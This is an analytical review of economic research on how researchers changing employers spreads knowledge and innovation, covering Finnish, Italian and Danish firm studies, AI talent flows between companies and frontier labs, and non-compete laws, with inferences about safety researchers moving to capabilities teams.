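Maliranta and colleagues looked at business performance instead of patents, because knowledge that is new to a firm may still not be useful to it. They compared the staff of 1,339 Finnish firms, with about 200,000 employees, at the end of 1995 and the end of 2000. They sorted the people hired in between by whether they had done research at their old employer and whether they did it at the new one. Then they related the share of each kind of hire to the firm's growth in productivity (value added per worker) and profitability.

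The figures below give the difference in growth over five years, in percentage points, when a group made up one percentage point more of the workforce:

| Hires who had done research at another firm | Productivity | Profitability |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 or under, hired for other work | +4.5 | +3.9 |
| Over 35, hired for other work | +5.2 | +4.5 |
| Aged 35 or under, hired for research | −0.7 | −1.5 |
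| Over 35, hired for research | +1.7 | +1.9 |

The figures for non-research jobs are statistically significant, but those for research jobs could easily be due to chance. Maliranta and colleagues think that former researchers in other jobs bring knowledge that the firm can copy and use at once. Knowledge that has to go through a research department may take longer to benefit the firm. The new hires had been in their jobs for only about two and a half years on average, and other studies of Finnish firms had found that research spending took at least three to five years to produce results.

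The large effects are also very uncertain. Former researchers in other jobs made up only 0.3% of the average firm's workforce, so one extra percentage point is a big change. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.9 estimate runs from about 0.2 to 7.6. When the team used a method that limits the influence of unusual firms, the two profitability effects fell to 1.6 and 1.8. If the whole productivity gain came from the new hires' own work, each would have to produce five or six times as much as a typical colleague. They may also have made their colleagues more productive, but the firms that hired them may already have been improving.

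### Whether the hires caused the gains

Maliranta and colleagues recognised that firms with good prospects hire more people, but their sample was too small to use instrumental variables. Good workers can also choose employers that are doing well, which makes hiring look more useful than it is. The people who move also aren't typical. Palomeras and Melero (2010) studied inventors at IBM and argue that those whose knowledge is most valuable to other firms are the most likely to leave.

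*Inventors' Coworker Networks and Innovation* (Di Addario, Feng and Serafinelli, 2025) dealt with much of this by studying workplace closures. When a workplace closes, its inventors need new jobs regardless of how potential employers are doing. The researchers linked European patent applications to Italian social-security records for 1987 to 2008, covering a part of central and north-eastern Italy known for its clusters of small manufacturers. They looked for firms that already employed a former colleague of an inventor who lost their job in a closure, because people often find work through such contacts.

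They found 633 of these firms. Over the five years starting with the closure, the firms filed an average of 0.095 more patent applications a year than they otherwise would have. That is a large rise, since the average firm in the data filed 0.038 a year and 90% never filed any.

Di Addario and colleagues then used the closures as an instrument for hiring. They estimated that a firm that hired an inventor through a contact filed about 0.6 more patent applications a year for five years. When they left out every application that named the new inventor, the increase was still about 0.36. So more than half of the gain seems to have come from applications that named only other employees, which suggests that existing staff learned from the newcomer.

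A closure might also have helped nearby firms by removing a competitor. The team tested this by looking at firms in the same area and industry that had no contact with the inventor, and found no significant change in their patenting.

This is the most convincing evidence that hiring an inventor makes a firm more inventive, though the 0.6 may be too high. The estimate assumes that the closure helped the firm only by letting it hire the inventor. If the same contacts also brought in other skilled people from the closed workplace, the estimate would include the effect of their work as well as the inventor's. It also combines the labour-supply and knowledge-transfer channels, because an inventor brings talent as well as what she learned at her old firm. The average firm had 47 employees, so one inventor changed it far more than one researcher would change a frontier lab.

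A larger forced migration had a similar result. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), whose work Di Addario and colleagues review, studied German Jewish chemists who fled to the United States after 1933. American inventors then patented more in the refugees' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. The chemists were fleeing persecution, so they are unlikely to have gone to America because those fields were about to grow there. But Waldinger (2012) found that even very good scientists had no effect on the productivity of the scientists around them.

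### What the old employer gets back

In *Does the mobility of R&D labor increase innovation?*, Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde (2015) studied all Danish firms that did research and development between 1999 and 2004. Firms that hired research workers patented more, especially if the workers came from firms that also patented. The workers' old employers patented more too, as long as the workers had left for another patenting firm. An earlier version, *Labor Mobility, Social Network Effects, and Innovative Activity* (2011), suggested that people who leave stay in touch with their former colleagues, and that the old firm gains more from this contact than it loses from their departure.

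In *The drive to innovate increases when employees change jobs*, an article from Copenhagen Business School, Rønde says that someone who changes jobs contributes six times as much to the new firm's patent applications as a similar employee who hasn't moved. He says they also contribute three times as much to their old firm's applications as they would have by staying. If these figures are taken literally, an employee who would have added one patent application by staying adds nine by leaving, three at the old firm and six at the new one. The job change alone is unlikely to cause so large an increase.

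Written Description suspects that growth in research causes job changes, rather than the other way round. In a booming field, firms hire from each other and also patent more, even when they lose people. The post's main reason for doubt is that the old firm's gain depended on how much the new firm patented, not on how much the person who moved did. Kaiser and colleagues answer that patent growth at the old and new firms went along with citations between them, which suggests that knowledge was flowing, and that the results held up after they allowed for growth in each industry and the timing of job changes. The second answer is more convincing, because firms in the same field would cite each other anyway.

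A rise in patents also may not mean that firms invented more. According to Maliranta and colleagues, Kim and Marschke (2005) argued that a company that expects to lose scientists will patent more, to protect its inventions from them, and will spend less on research. So when a Danish firm lost someone to a rival that patented heavily, it may simply have hurried to patent what that person knew.

Frequent job changes can also go with less innovation. In 11 OECD countries between 1980 and 2017, a one-standard-deviation rise in the rate at which workers changed jobs was associated with about 19% fewer patents. That figure covers all workers, so it doesn't contradict the Danish results for researchers, but it is a reason not to assume more movement always helps.

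Other evidence suggests that old and new employers stay connected. ESMT Berlin's *How mobility of R&D workers opens new avenues* describes a study based on interviews with managers in the pharmaceutical industry. The managers worried about losing secrets when scientists left for competitors, but the scientists who moved also created a link between the two companies that could make later collaboration easier.

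### Who pays for the knowledge

A researcher's salary at a new employer may include payment for the knowledge she brings. Møen (2005), in *Is Mobility of Technical Personnel a Source of R&D Spillovers?*, reasoned that research also trains the people who do it, so they should be willing to accept lower pay while they learn if they expect that learning to raise their pay later. Suppose an engineer who could earn 100 a year elsewhere takes 90 at a firm with an excellent research department. A few years later she earns 120, either at a rival or at the same firm if it wants to keep her. By accepting the lower salary at the start, she paid her first employer for some of what she learned there.

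Møen tested this on roughly 30,000 workers at 750 plants in the Norwegian machinery and equipment industry between 1986 and 1995. Technical staff at research-intensive firms did earn less early in their careers and more later on. He concluded that wages account for at least part of the value of the knowledge workers carry. Magnani (2006) ran the same test on American manufacturing and found that pay rose faster in research-intensive industries, but there was little sign that it started lower. She measured research by industry rather than by firm, which may have hidden lower starting pay.

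Wages don't seem to reflect the full value of what workers bring to a new employer. Balsvik (2009) studied workers in Norway who moved from multinational companies to other firms. Their new workplaces gained more in productivity than the workers gained in pay, and she took the difference to be a true spillover. The Finnish results suggest the same, because profits rose along with productivity when firms hired former researchers for non-research jobs.

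Economists want to know whether companies lose so much knowledge through departures that they do too little research. If wages cover the loss, a company has more reason to keep investing. But this doesn't reduce leakage, because a lab that pays a researcher exactly what her knowledge is worth can still use that knowledge to build a more powerful model. Covering the loss could even increase leakage slightly by making capabilities research a better investment for the lab that trained her.

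### Employees who start their own firms

Some workers use what they have learned to start a competitor. In Franco and Filson's (2006) model, as summarised by Maliranta and colleagues, employees can learn to imitate their employer's technology and may then leave to use it in their own firm. They accept lower wages in return for this opportunity. The model predicts that the most technically advanced companies will produce the most new firms, and Franco and Filson found this pattern in the hard-disk industry.

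Anthropic fits the pattern, since its founders came from OpenAI. But in the model, new firms are good for society, and too few workers leave to start them. That is reasonable for disk drives, where imitation gives customers cheaper and better products. Someone who thinks AI companies are already racing dangerously fast would count an extra competitor as a harm, even if it also made AI cheaper and better.

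A pretraining researcher who joins a rival has to fit her ideas into its existing plans, but if she founds a company, she can build it around them. An average from studies of ordinary job moves would not reflect this difference.

### What a safety researcher would bring to a capabilities team

These studies cover Danish laboratories, Italian manufacturers and semiconductor companies, so any conclusion about AI safety researchers is an inference. How well the findings apply depends on the kind of job change.

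A safety researcher who joins the pretraining team at her own lab brings her labour and perhaps some skills that the team lacks. The results from Song and colleagues suggest that people with unusual expertise have more to teach, and a specialist in detecting deception may know more than a pretraining team about misleading test results. But their study covered moves between firms. Two teams in the same lab can already talk to each other, so the pretraining team might learn most of this without hiring her.

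A trainee who goes straight from a fellowship to a capabilities team is more like a new graduate than an experienced inventor. *The Role of University Scientist Mobility for Industrial Innovation* (2013), another study of Danish research workers, found that new recruits contributed more to innovation than long-serving staff. Former university researchers contributed more than recent graduates, but only at firms that had recently hired other university researchers. By analogy, a fellow with a doctorate and years of research experience would probably add more than one who had just learned machine learning, and most of what she added would come from her university rather than the fellowship.

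The studies apply best to a safety researcher who leaves one frontier lab for a capabilities team at another. What she can take with her depends first on whether she only tested finished models or worked closely enough with the pretraining team to learn its methods.

How much the new employer gains also depends on the job the worker takes. In the Finnish study, firms gained most clearly when they hired former researchers into jobs outside research. A similar case would be an engineer who knows how to train a model on human preferences and joins a product team that can use the method almost immediately. If she joins a pretraining research team instead, the closest comparison is a researcher hired to do research, and the study found no clear gain from those hires. That is weak reassurance, because the benefits in Finland may have come too late for the study to detect, and they would come much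 sooner in AI, where teams can test an idea in days or weeks.

The Danish results bear on whether a move between labs speeds up AI as a whole or only helps one lab catch up with another. If both the old and the new employer become more inventive, total invention rises. A safety researcher might stay in touch with her old team, but safety researchers are freer than most lab staff to discuss their work with people at other companies, so she might mostly pass safety knowledge back. Her contract presumably forbids her to discuss either lab's training methods, but the Danish firms also had secrets to protect.

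The Italian study suggests that a newcomer's effect on her colleagues could be larger than her own output. In a company of 47 people, she can talk to everyone who matters. In a lab with thousands of employees, she would mainly influence her own team, so the size of that team is a better guide to her effect than the size of the company. A small team that decides how to train the next model could learn a lot from one person who had seen a rival do it differently.

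## How AI workers move between firms and what the firms gain

Most of the inventors and engineers in these older studies did not work on AI. More recently, researchers have followed AI workers from job to job, using career histories that people post online. They adapted a method that economists developed for information technology (IT) workers, such as programmers and database administrators.

### The benchmark from information technology

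Economists often tested for knowledge spillovers by asking whether a company was more productive when other firms in its region or industry invested heavily. In *Job Hopping, Knowledge Spillovers, and Regional Returns to Information Technology Investments*, Tambe and Hitt (2010) explain why this test can mislead. If demand rises for something made in Silicon Valley, sales and investment may go up at many firms there, even if none has learned anything from the others.

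Tambe and Hitt instead measured IT investment at the firms each company had hired IT staff from. Their data came from a job board where about ten million people posted or updated their career histories in 2007. According to Brookings, a research institute in Washington, the IT workers in the data made up as much as a sixth of the American IT workforce over 20 years.

A later version, *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth* (2014), estimated how much companies gained from other firms' IT investments by hiring those firms' workers. Over two decades, these gains contributed 20 to 30% as much to productivity growth as the companies' own IT investments did. The effect appeared only for IT workers. This is reassuring because firms that hire from each other tend to be alike, and similarity alone should produce the same pattern when they hire each other's sales staff.

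### Measuring the AI know-how behind a hire

In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) applied this method to AI. Using data from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, they searched more than 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network" in job titles and descriptions. About 1.2 million people matched, or roughly 0.2% of the total.

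Next they mapped these people's job changes. Of 3,502 publicly traded companies, 2,189 had hired AI workers, from nearly 16,000 firms. Each hire counted for five years.

They then calculated an "AI pool" for each company, which is the average share of AI workers at the firms it hired from, weighted by how many AI workers came from each. Suppose a retailer hired three AI workers from a bank where 1% of staff worked on AI, and one from a start-up where 20% did. Then:

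AI pool = (¾ × 1%) + (¼ × 20%) = 5.75%

Finally, they put the pool into a production function, an equation that relates a company's output to what it uses. Theirs is a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together, so it becomes a sum when written in logarithms. With the estimates filled in, it is:

log(sales) = 0.498 log(materials) + 0.326 log(capital) + 0.223 log(other staff) + 0.014 log(AI staff) + 0.005 log(AI pool) + adjustments

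The adjustments account for industry, year, and advertising and research spending. Each number is the percentage rise in sales when that input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. It also approximates the input's share in producing the company's output, so Wang and colleagues describe the AI pool's contribution as about 0.5%. A company with twice the AI pool of an otherwise identical one would have about 0.35% higher sales.

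The pool's coefficient is about a third of the coefficient for a company's own AI staff. This is fairly close to the ratio Tambe and Hitt found for IT, although they compared contributions to growth.

Only 6,751 of the 49,028 yearly company records, about 14%, have an AI pool above zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added half of the smallest positive value to every pool. If the smallest positive pool were 0.002%, they would add 0.001%. A company with a pool of 1% would then appear to have about a thousand times the pool of a company that had hired no AI workers, and the equation would predict 3.5% higher sales for it. The coefficient therefore probably depends heavily on the contrast between companies that hired AI workers and companies that didn't, which is weak evidence about what the workers had learned in their previous jobs.

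The equation also compares different companies in the same industry, rather than the same company before and after it hired. A well-run bank may both sell more and more easily attract people from firms that are strong in AI. Wang and colleagues chose this comparison because a company's sources of AI staff change little over time.

### Whether AI spillovers are larger than IT spillovers

Earlier studies put the contribution of IT spillovers at 2 to 3%, several times the 0.5% for AI. But IT workers make up about 2% of the workforce, ten times the share of AI workers. Wang and colleagues conclude that, relative to the number of workers, AI spillovers are two to three times as large. Dividing each contribution by the workforce share gives:

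AI: 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5

IT: 2 ÷ 2 = 1, or 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5

On these figures, the AI spillover is about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large per worker, slightly less than the paper's range, but still smaller in total.

The comparison looks less secure once the equation includes hiring from firms with many other IT workers. The coefficient for the AI pool falls from 0.005 to 0.002, and the coefficient for the IT pool is 0.005. More than half of the original AI effect may therefore have come from hiring from firms that were good at IT in general. With the lower coefficient, the AI spillover per worker is 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1, no larger than the earlier estimates for IT. But if IT workers are also about 2% of the workforce in this sample, the new IT figure is only 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25, and the AI figure is four times as large. Whether AI know-how spreads unusually well through hiring depends on which IT estimate is used.

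### Flat and experimental employers

Wang and colleagues expected AI workers from some firms to contribute more to a new employer than AI workers from others. Companies usually install ordinary business software by following standard procedures, so a large, orderly employer is a good place to learn how. An AI model, by contrast, needs repeated testing on a particular company's data and customers. An engineer learns more about this if she can run experiments and talk directly to the people who use the results, and she can use that experience at another firm.

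To test the idea, the researchers measured how many employees at each source firm had jobs involving prototypes or experiments such as A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different customers. They also measured the firm's flatness, or how few layers of management it had for its size. When they added either measure to the equation, it had a positive coefficient, and the ordinary AI pool no longer had a clear effect. When they added both, only flatness still had a clear effect.

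Workers from these firms also tended to list more roles in their job titles and to receive larger pay rises when they moved. Their new employers registered trademarks and patents more often. These findings fit the idea that flat, experimental firms produce versatile people. But the tests include companies without AI hires, so some of the pattern may again reflect differences between companies that hired AI workers and those that didn't.

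The measure of flatness is also doubtful. It divides a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, which can be at most 12. A company with 50,000 employees on ten levels scores 5,000, while a start-up with 100 employees on four levels scores 25. Large companies will therefore nearly always look flatter, so the result could just mean that firms benefit from hiring from large companies, as earlier studies found for IT. In the summary statistics, the average flatness of the companies a firm hires from has a maximum of exactly 12, which is also the largest possible number of levels. If the researchers accidentally used the number of levels instead, the result would favour hiring from hierarchical firms.

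The finding about experiments is easier to interpret but weaker. It loses statistical significance without California-based companies in the sample. Frontier labs run experiments constantly, so their former staff could plausibly have a lot to teach, but this study can't establish that they do.

### Two attempts to isolate the effect of hiring

Because successful companies may choose to hire from AI-intensive firms, Wang and colleagues also used two instrumental variables. The first is the average strictness of non-compete enforcement in the states a company's AI workers came from. With this instrument, the coefficient for the AI pool was 0.007, slightly above the original 0.005.

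One of several reasons to doubt that enforcement in those states affects a company's sales only through its AI pool is that companies choose where to recruit, even though they don't set their state's law. A successful company that can attract people from California will have a different score from a weaker one that hires locally, so the instrument partly measures the company's own quality.

Non-compete law can also affect sales directly. A company that hires mostly in its home state faces the same rules when its own employees want to leave. Strict enforcement may protect it from new competitors, or change how much it invests in equipment and training. Wang and colleagues reply that many companies hire AI workers from other states, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also repeated the analysis without companies based in California, where non-competes are banned, and got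 similar estimates. But the remaining companies could still hire from California, so California's law still affected their scores.

Among companies that had hired AI workers, sales were higher when the workers came from states with stricter enforcement. This is also puzzling, because strict enforcement should make people with valuable experience harder to hire. Perhaps employers in those states train their staff better because they expect to keep them, but then the law would affect workers' skills as well as where companies hire.

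If a retailer hired AI workers from a bank and a carmaker, the second instrument is the average AI pool of those two firms, which depends on where those firms had recruited. The researchers assume that this average affects the retailer's sales only through the retailer's own AI pool. But firms that exchange staff are often in the same city or line of business, so a local boom could raise hiring and sales at all of them. Tambe and Hitt had tried to avoid this problem.

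The researchers checked both instruments on companies with no AI pool, whose sales should be unrelated to the instruments, and found no statistically significant relationship. But for the second instrument, the estimate for these companies was 0.277, compared with 0.039 for companies with a pool. The 0.277 estimate was so imprecise that the true figure could be zero or much larger than 0.039, so the check can't rule out that the instrument affects sales other than through the AI pool. The second instrument also raised the coefficient for flatness from 0.007 to 0.077. Wang and colleagues sensibly draw conclusions only about the direction of these effects.

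Mass layoffs might provide a better test, as workplace closures did in the Italian study of inventors. *Inter-Industry IT Spillovers After the Dot-Com Bust* (Tambe, 2012) used the timing and location of layoffs at internet companies to study whether their know-how spread to other industries. A similar study could follow the more than 600 people whom Meta cut from its AI division in October 2025, although Meta presumably chose whom to keep.

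### Companies that use AI and labs that build it

Even if the estimates are right, they mostly concern companies that use AI in some other business. The average company in the data had 16 AI workers. A retail employee who predicts demand with textbook methods would count as one if her job description mentioned the right software. The sample includes Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, so their gains from hiring are missing, though they could appear as firms that AI workers left.

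The study also measures sales, which may have little to do with capabilities. A retailer that uses an existing model to waste less food may increase its sales without advancing the most capable models. Frontier labs want different things from a new researcher, such as the result of an expensive experiment that a rival never published. The study therefore doesn't cover the case of a safety researcher who moves to a rival's pretraining team.

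### Firms at the centre of the hiring network

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses data from Revelio Labs, but looks at which companies attract AI workers and how investors value them. It maps moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022, separately for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, as the top tenth of companies that hired any AI workers increased their share of those hires from 55.8% to 73.0%. The equivalent share for other workers stayed near 83%. Companies that had already hired many AI workers also attracted a more than proportional share of new ones. In the United States, a company with ten times as many past AI hires as another could expect about eleven times as many new ones, compared with nine times as many for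 other staff.

Yet the most central companies changed quite often. Li and colleagues measured centrality with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it attracts many AI workers, especially from other companies with high scores. These are the shares of companies in the top tenth that were still there a year later:

| Market | AI workers' network | Other workers' network |
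|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% |
| Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% |

A small group of companies therefore takes a growing share of AI workers, but other companies can still join that group. If the same is true of frontier labs, a new lab could quickly build a strong team from its rivals' staff, as Anthropic did.

Li and colleagues then found that an increase of one standard deviation in a company's centrality score was associated with an enterprise value about 2.3% higher the next year. Enterprise value is roughly what it would cost to buy the whole company, including its debts. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they compared each company with itself over time, and they accounted for its assets and how many AI and other staff it had. The link with earnings was weaker, at about 1.3%, and could be due to chance.

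They also studied about 140 companies that suddenly became much more central, and matched each with a similar company that hadn't. The two groups had followed similar paths beforehand, but in the years afterwards the companies that became more central were worth around 10% more on average. Their sales also rose, but there was no clear rise in their profits.

None of this proves that the new workers brought useful knowledge, because good prospects can attract engineers and investors at the same time. If a company is about to win a large contract for AI software, engineers may want to join and the share price may rise, even if the new hires teach their colleagues nothing. Matching companies on past performance can't fully solve this, because engineers and investors may both be reacting to news about the future. Li and colleagues acknowledge that strategy and business prospects may explain the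 link, and recommend connecting workers' past experience to later patents and products.

Another of their results shows why it is risky to treat such associations as causes. In the same calculation, companies with more AI employees had lower values once the other factors were taken into account, but few people would conclude that hiring AI workers makes a company less valuable. The researchers also define AI work broadly, with 213 search terms that include "semiconductor" and "virtual reality", so some of the workers probably never built an AI model.

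### Moves between frontier labs

Zeki Data, a British data company, studied 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, using public information gathered in August 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The data leave out managers, interns and non-technical staff, and may miss people who share little about their careers online.

In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

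These ratios depend heavily on how fast each lab is growing. If two labs each lose ten researchers, and one hires 20 while the other hires 220, their ratios are 2 to 1 and 22 to 1, even though the same number of people have left each lab with knowledge that a rival could use. Since 2022, technical staff has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind, so some of the difference in their ratios comes from growth rather than loyalty.

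Where people go when they leave is more useful for judging knowledge transfer. Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% joined another large AI developer. Others started companies. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, for example, left with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop. Nolan gives percentages but not the number of people who left, so the total flow of knowledge could be large or quite small.

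DeepMind may have gained more specialists in large language models and in systems that also handle images or sound than it lost, although Zeki says it had a net loss of this expertise. These subjects were the speciality of 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind would have lost about 19 of these specialists in 100 departures and gained about 31 in 200 arrivals. It could still have lost particularly valuable people, such as Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on its Gemini models and went to OpenAI in June 2026.

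Anthropic was already gaining engineers from its rivals a year earlier. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction, and almost eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI.

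DeepMind's recruitment weakened at about the time it made publishing harder. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some sensitive papers, to keep competitors from benefiting. Zeki's researchers think this may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to publish. If so, withholding results can partly defeat its purpose, because researchers who leave for a rival may take the unpublished results with them.

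*Pathways to AGI* (2026), a history of the people behind the leading models, treats job changes as an important way for knowledge to spread between labs. It traces nearly every significant frontier model back through OpenAI, which had recruited heavily from Google Brain, a former Google AI research group. This makes it very plausible that knowledge moved with the people, but it can't show how much sooner any model arrived because someone changed jobs.

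The history also describes the network of people at these labs as small and dense, which could reduce what each new hire adds. In *Are All Spillovers Created Equal?* (2018), Wu, Jin and Hitt found that companies became more productive when they hired IT workers from a varied network of firms. A lab that has already hired twenty people from DeepMind may learn less from the next one than a lab that has hired none. But AI methods change so quickly that someone who left DeepMind last week may know things that last year's recruits don't.

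Zeki's job categories would include many safety researchers, whose titles are often "research scientist" or "member of technical staff", but the published figures don't separate them from other workers. A count of people who left a safety team at one lab and joined a capabilities team at another would be much more useful for this debate. Zeki might be able to produce one from the same public profiles, at least for people who name their teams.

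## What non-compete laws show about mobility and innovation

If job changes only shifted progress from one company to another, preventing them would leave total innovation unchanged. Most studies of hiring can't test this, because they measure only the firm that gains the worker. Non-compete law allows a better test, because a ruling that makes it harder to hire workers away affects employers across a state, including those that would otherwise have lost people. If the state's total innovation falls after such a ruling, job changes were probably adding to it.

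### Two opposing predictions

In 1999 the legal scholar Ronald Gilson proposed that non-compete law helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology corridor outside Boston. Courts in California refused to enforce non-competes, while those in Massachusetts generally did enforce them, so engineers and their ideas could move more freely in California. According to *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008), Gilson considered California's rule a historical accident of hurried nineteenth-century law-making. He thought it had caused both the valley's rapid job-changing and its unusual business culture.

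This is hard to test by comparing two regions that differ in so many ways. Marx and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that computer workers changed employers within their own region more often in California than elsewhere, but couldn't tell whether the law or local culture was responsible.

The opposing prediction is that companies invest less in research when staff can leave with the results. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a new method. The engineer who knows it best can then take it to a rival, or demand a large pay rise to stay. A company that expects this may decide not to spend the money, and an enforceable non-compete would reduce the risk.

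Both predictions can be partly right. Suppose two firms each develop 10 useful ideas a year, and half of each firm's ideas reach the other through people who change jobs. Each firm can then use 15 ideas. If a new law stops these moves and each firm responds by developing 12 ideas, each can use only 12. But if only a tenth of the ideas had been spreading, each firm could use 11 before the law, so it gains one idea. In this simple case, the law helps only if it raises each firm's own output by a larger percentage than the percentage of ideas that used to spread.

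Chang, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effect of Noncompete Enforceability on Productivity* that the effect on productivity is just as hard to predict. Enforcing non-competes might encourage companies to invest, but it might also discourage effort, keep people in jobs that don't suit them and reduce the number of new firms. To estimate the net effect, Chang and colleagues assembled data on manufacturing in every state from 1987 to 2021, including value added per worker. Manufacturing productivity is very different from AI capabilities, since a factory can become more productive without inventing anything.

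### Michigan's accidental reform

Michigan banned non-competes in 1905. In March 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed the ban along with other old statutes, apparently by mistake. Non-competes don't appear anywhere in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis, and two Michigan lawyers told Marx and colleagues that nobody had campaigned for the change. Two years later the legislature limited non-competes to reasonable terms but didn't restore the ban.

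The mistake was useful to researchers because it means the change in law probably wasn't a response to how often Michigan's engineers were changing jobs.

Marx and colleagues used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had been active before the reform in Michigan or in one of ten states that still did not enforce non-competes: Alaska, California, Connecticut, Minnesota, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Washington and West Virginia. The researchers accounted for car makers separately because they dominated Michigan's economy and had their own booms and slumps.

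Outside the car industry, the rate at which Michigan's inventors changed jobs fell by 19.8% relative to the comparison states. The fall was larger for specialists. The rate fell by a further 12.4% for inventors whose patents were one standard deviation more concentrated in a few technical fields, and by a further 11% for those whose work drew more heavily on their own employer's patents.

Marx and colleagues had expected this pattern, because a non-compete usually bars people from joining competitors but lets them do the same work elsewhere. A programmer with common skills can leave a software company for a hospital, but nearly every employer that wants a speech-recognition scientist may be a competitor. The same should be true of a researcher who specialises in training very large models, since few organisations outside the frontier labs do that work.

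The 19.8% is a relative fall, because job changes in Michigan levelled off in the 1980s while they kept rising elsewhere. Some of the gap could therefore reflect California's technology boom. Judges also lost some of their early enthusiasm for enforcing non-competes. One of the lawyers rated enforcement in Michigan at 1 out of 10 before the reform, 8 just after it, and between 4 and 6 later.

Michigan offers much weaker evidence about innovation itself. Marx and colleagues compared its patenting with that of a "synthetic Michigan", a weighted mix of the other states chosen to resemble it before 1985. The two had similar patenting until 1995, when synthetic Michigan's began to exceed the real state's. But the mix was 57% Alaska and 36% California, an odd comparison for an industrial Midwestern state, so the decade of similar patenting is weak evidence that fewer job changes did little harm.

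### Changes in state law from 1991 to 2014

Studying many states reduces the risk of mistaking one state's bad luck for an effect of the law. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) uses an index that scores each state from 0 to 1 on how easily an employer can enforce a non-compete. The index combines seven legal questions, such as whether a judge may rewrite an agreement that goes too far. Virginia's score fell in 2002, for example, because a judge held that keeping one's job was not by itself adequate compensation for signing a non-compete after starting work.

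The index changed 73 times between 1991 and 2014, and court decisions caused about 90% of these changes. A judge deciding one employer's dispute is less likely than a legislature to be responding to the state's economy. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) used the same kind of data to show that tighter enforcement reduces workers' earnings and job moves, even across state borders.

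In the December 2024 revision of their paper on innovation, Johnson and colleagues compared 15 states that changed their non-compete laws with 11 that never did. They followed each state from four years before its first change to ten years after. They counted patents by the inventor's home state and gave more weight to those that later patents cited often.

An average tightening was 0.08 on the index. Within a technology field, the estimated effect on patents was:

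e^(−2.56 × 0.08) − 1 ≈ −18%

For a state as a whole, the fall was about 16%. The gap opened soon after the change in law and was still widening ten years later. The estimate was negative in 10 of the 15 states and close to zero in three others, so one or two unusual states can't explain it. Johnson and colleagues left California, Washington and Vermont out of the main comparison because patenting there had followed a very different trend. When they included these states, the effect was, if anything, larger.

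### Whether fewer patents mean less innovation

Patents could fall even if invention didn't, because a company that can keep its engineers has less need to patent what they know. Johnson and colleagues looked at drugs and medical devices, where companies patent almost everything because products are easy to copy. Patents fell a lot there too, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

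They also checked whether public companies became more likely to mention valuable trade secrets in their annual reports, and found almost no change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 87% of the reports already mentioned such secrets, and the measure would not change if one of those companies doubled the number of inventions it kept secret.

Johnson and colleagues found that stricter enforcement of non-competes reduced "breakthrough" patents by more than other patents, although the difference was only borderline significant. They defined breakthroughs as patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. If job changes mainly helped weak firms copy strong ones, restricting them should have prevented few breakthroughs.

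The investment argument was also partly right. Among public companies, an average tightening of non-compete laws raised spending on research and development, relative to the company's assets, by 10.4%. Spending on buildings and equipment didn't change. Yet the same companies' patents fell by 27%, or 32% when weighted by citations.

### What would happen if every state tightened its law

A fall in patenting in one state could be offset by a rise in another. If an engineer leaves Ohio to avoid a non-compete and patents the same invention in California, the national number of patents doesn't change.

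To allow for this, Johnson and colleagues compared technology fields across the whole country. Some fields happened to be more concentrated in states that later tightened their law. Those fields produced fewer patents nationwide, whereas their totals would have stayed the same if invention had simply moved across state lines. The results imply that if every state tightened its law by the average amount, citation-weighted patents would fall by 2.88 × 0.08, or about 23%. A field with half its inventors in tightening states would lose about half as much.

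The 23% is larger than the 18% fall within a single state, which suggests that a loss of ideas in one state also hurts inventors in others. Patents also fell in states that shared large employers with the state that tightened its law.

But comparing fields can overstate the national loss. If inventors leave an exposed field for another, the first field's loss is partly the second's gain, yet the comparison counts the whole difference between them as a national loss. There is some evidence that inventors switch fields this way.

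### Inventors who change industry or state

Mueller, in *Non-Compete Agreements and Labor Allocation Across Product Markets*, studied what inventors do when they can't join a competitor. Using patents from about 600,000 inventors at American companies, Mueller found that after a state tightened its non-compete law, about 1.5 more inventors in every 100 moved to a different industry each year, a 35% rise. The rise occurred only among inventors whose employers relied on non-competes, which makes it more likely that the law caused it.

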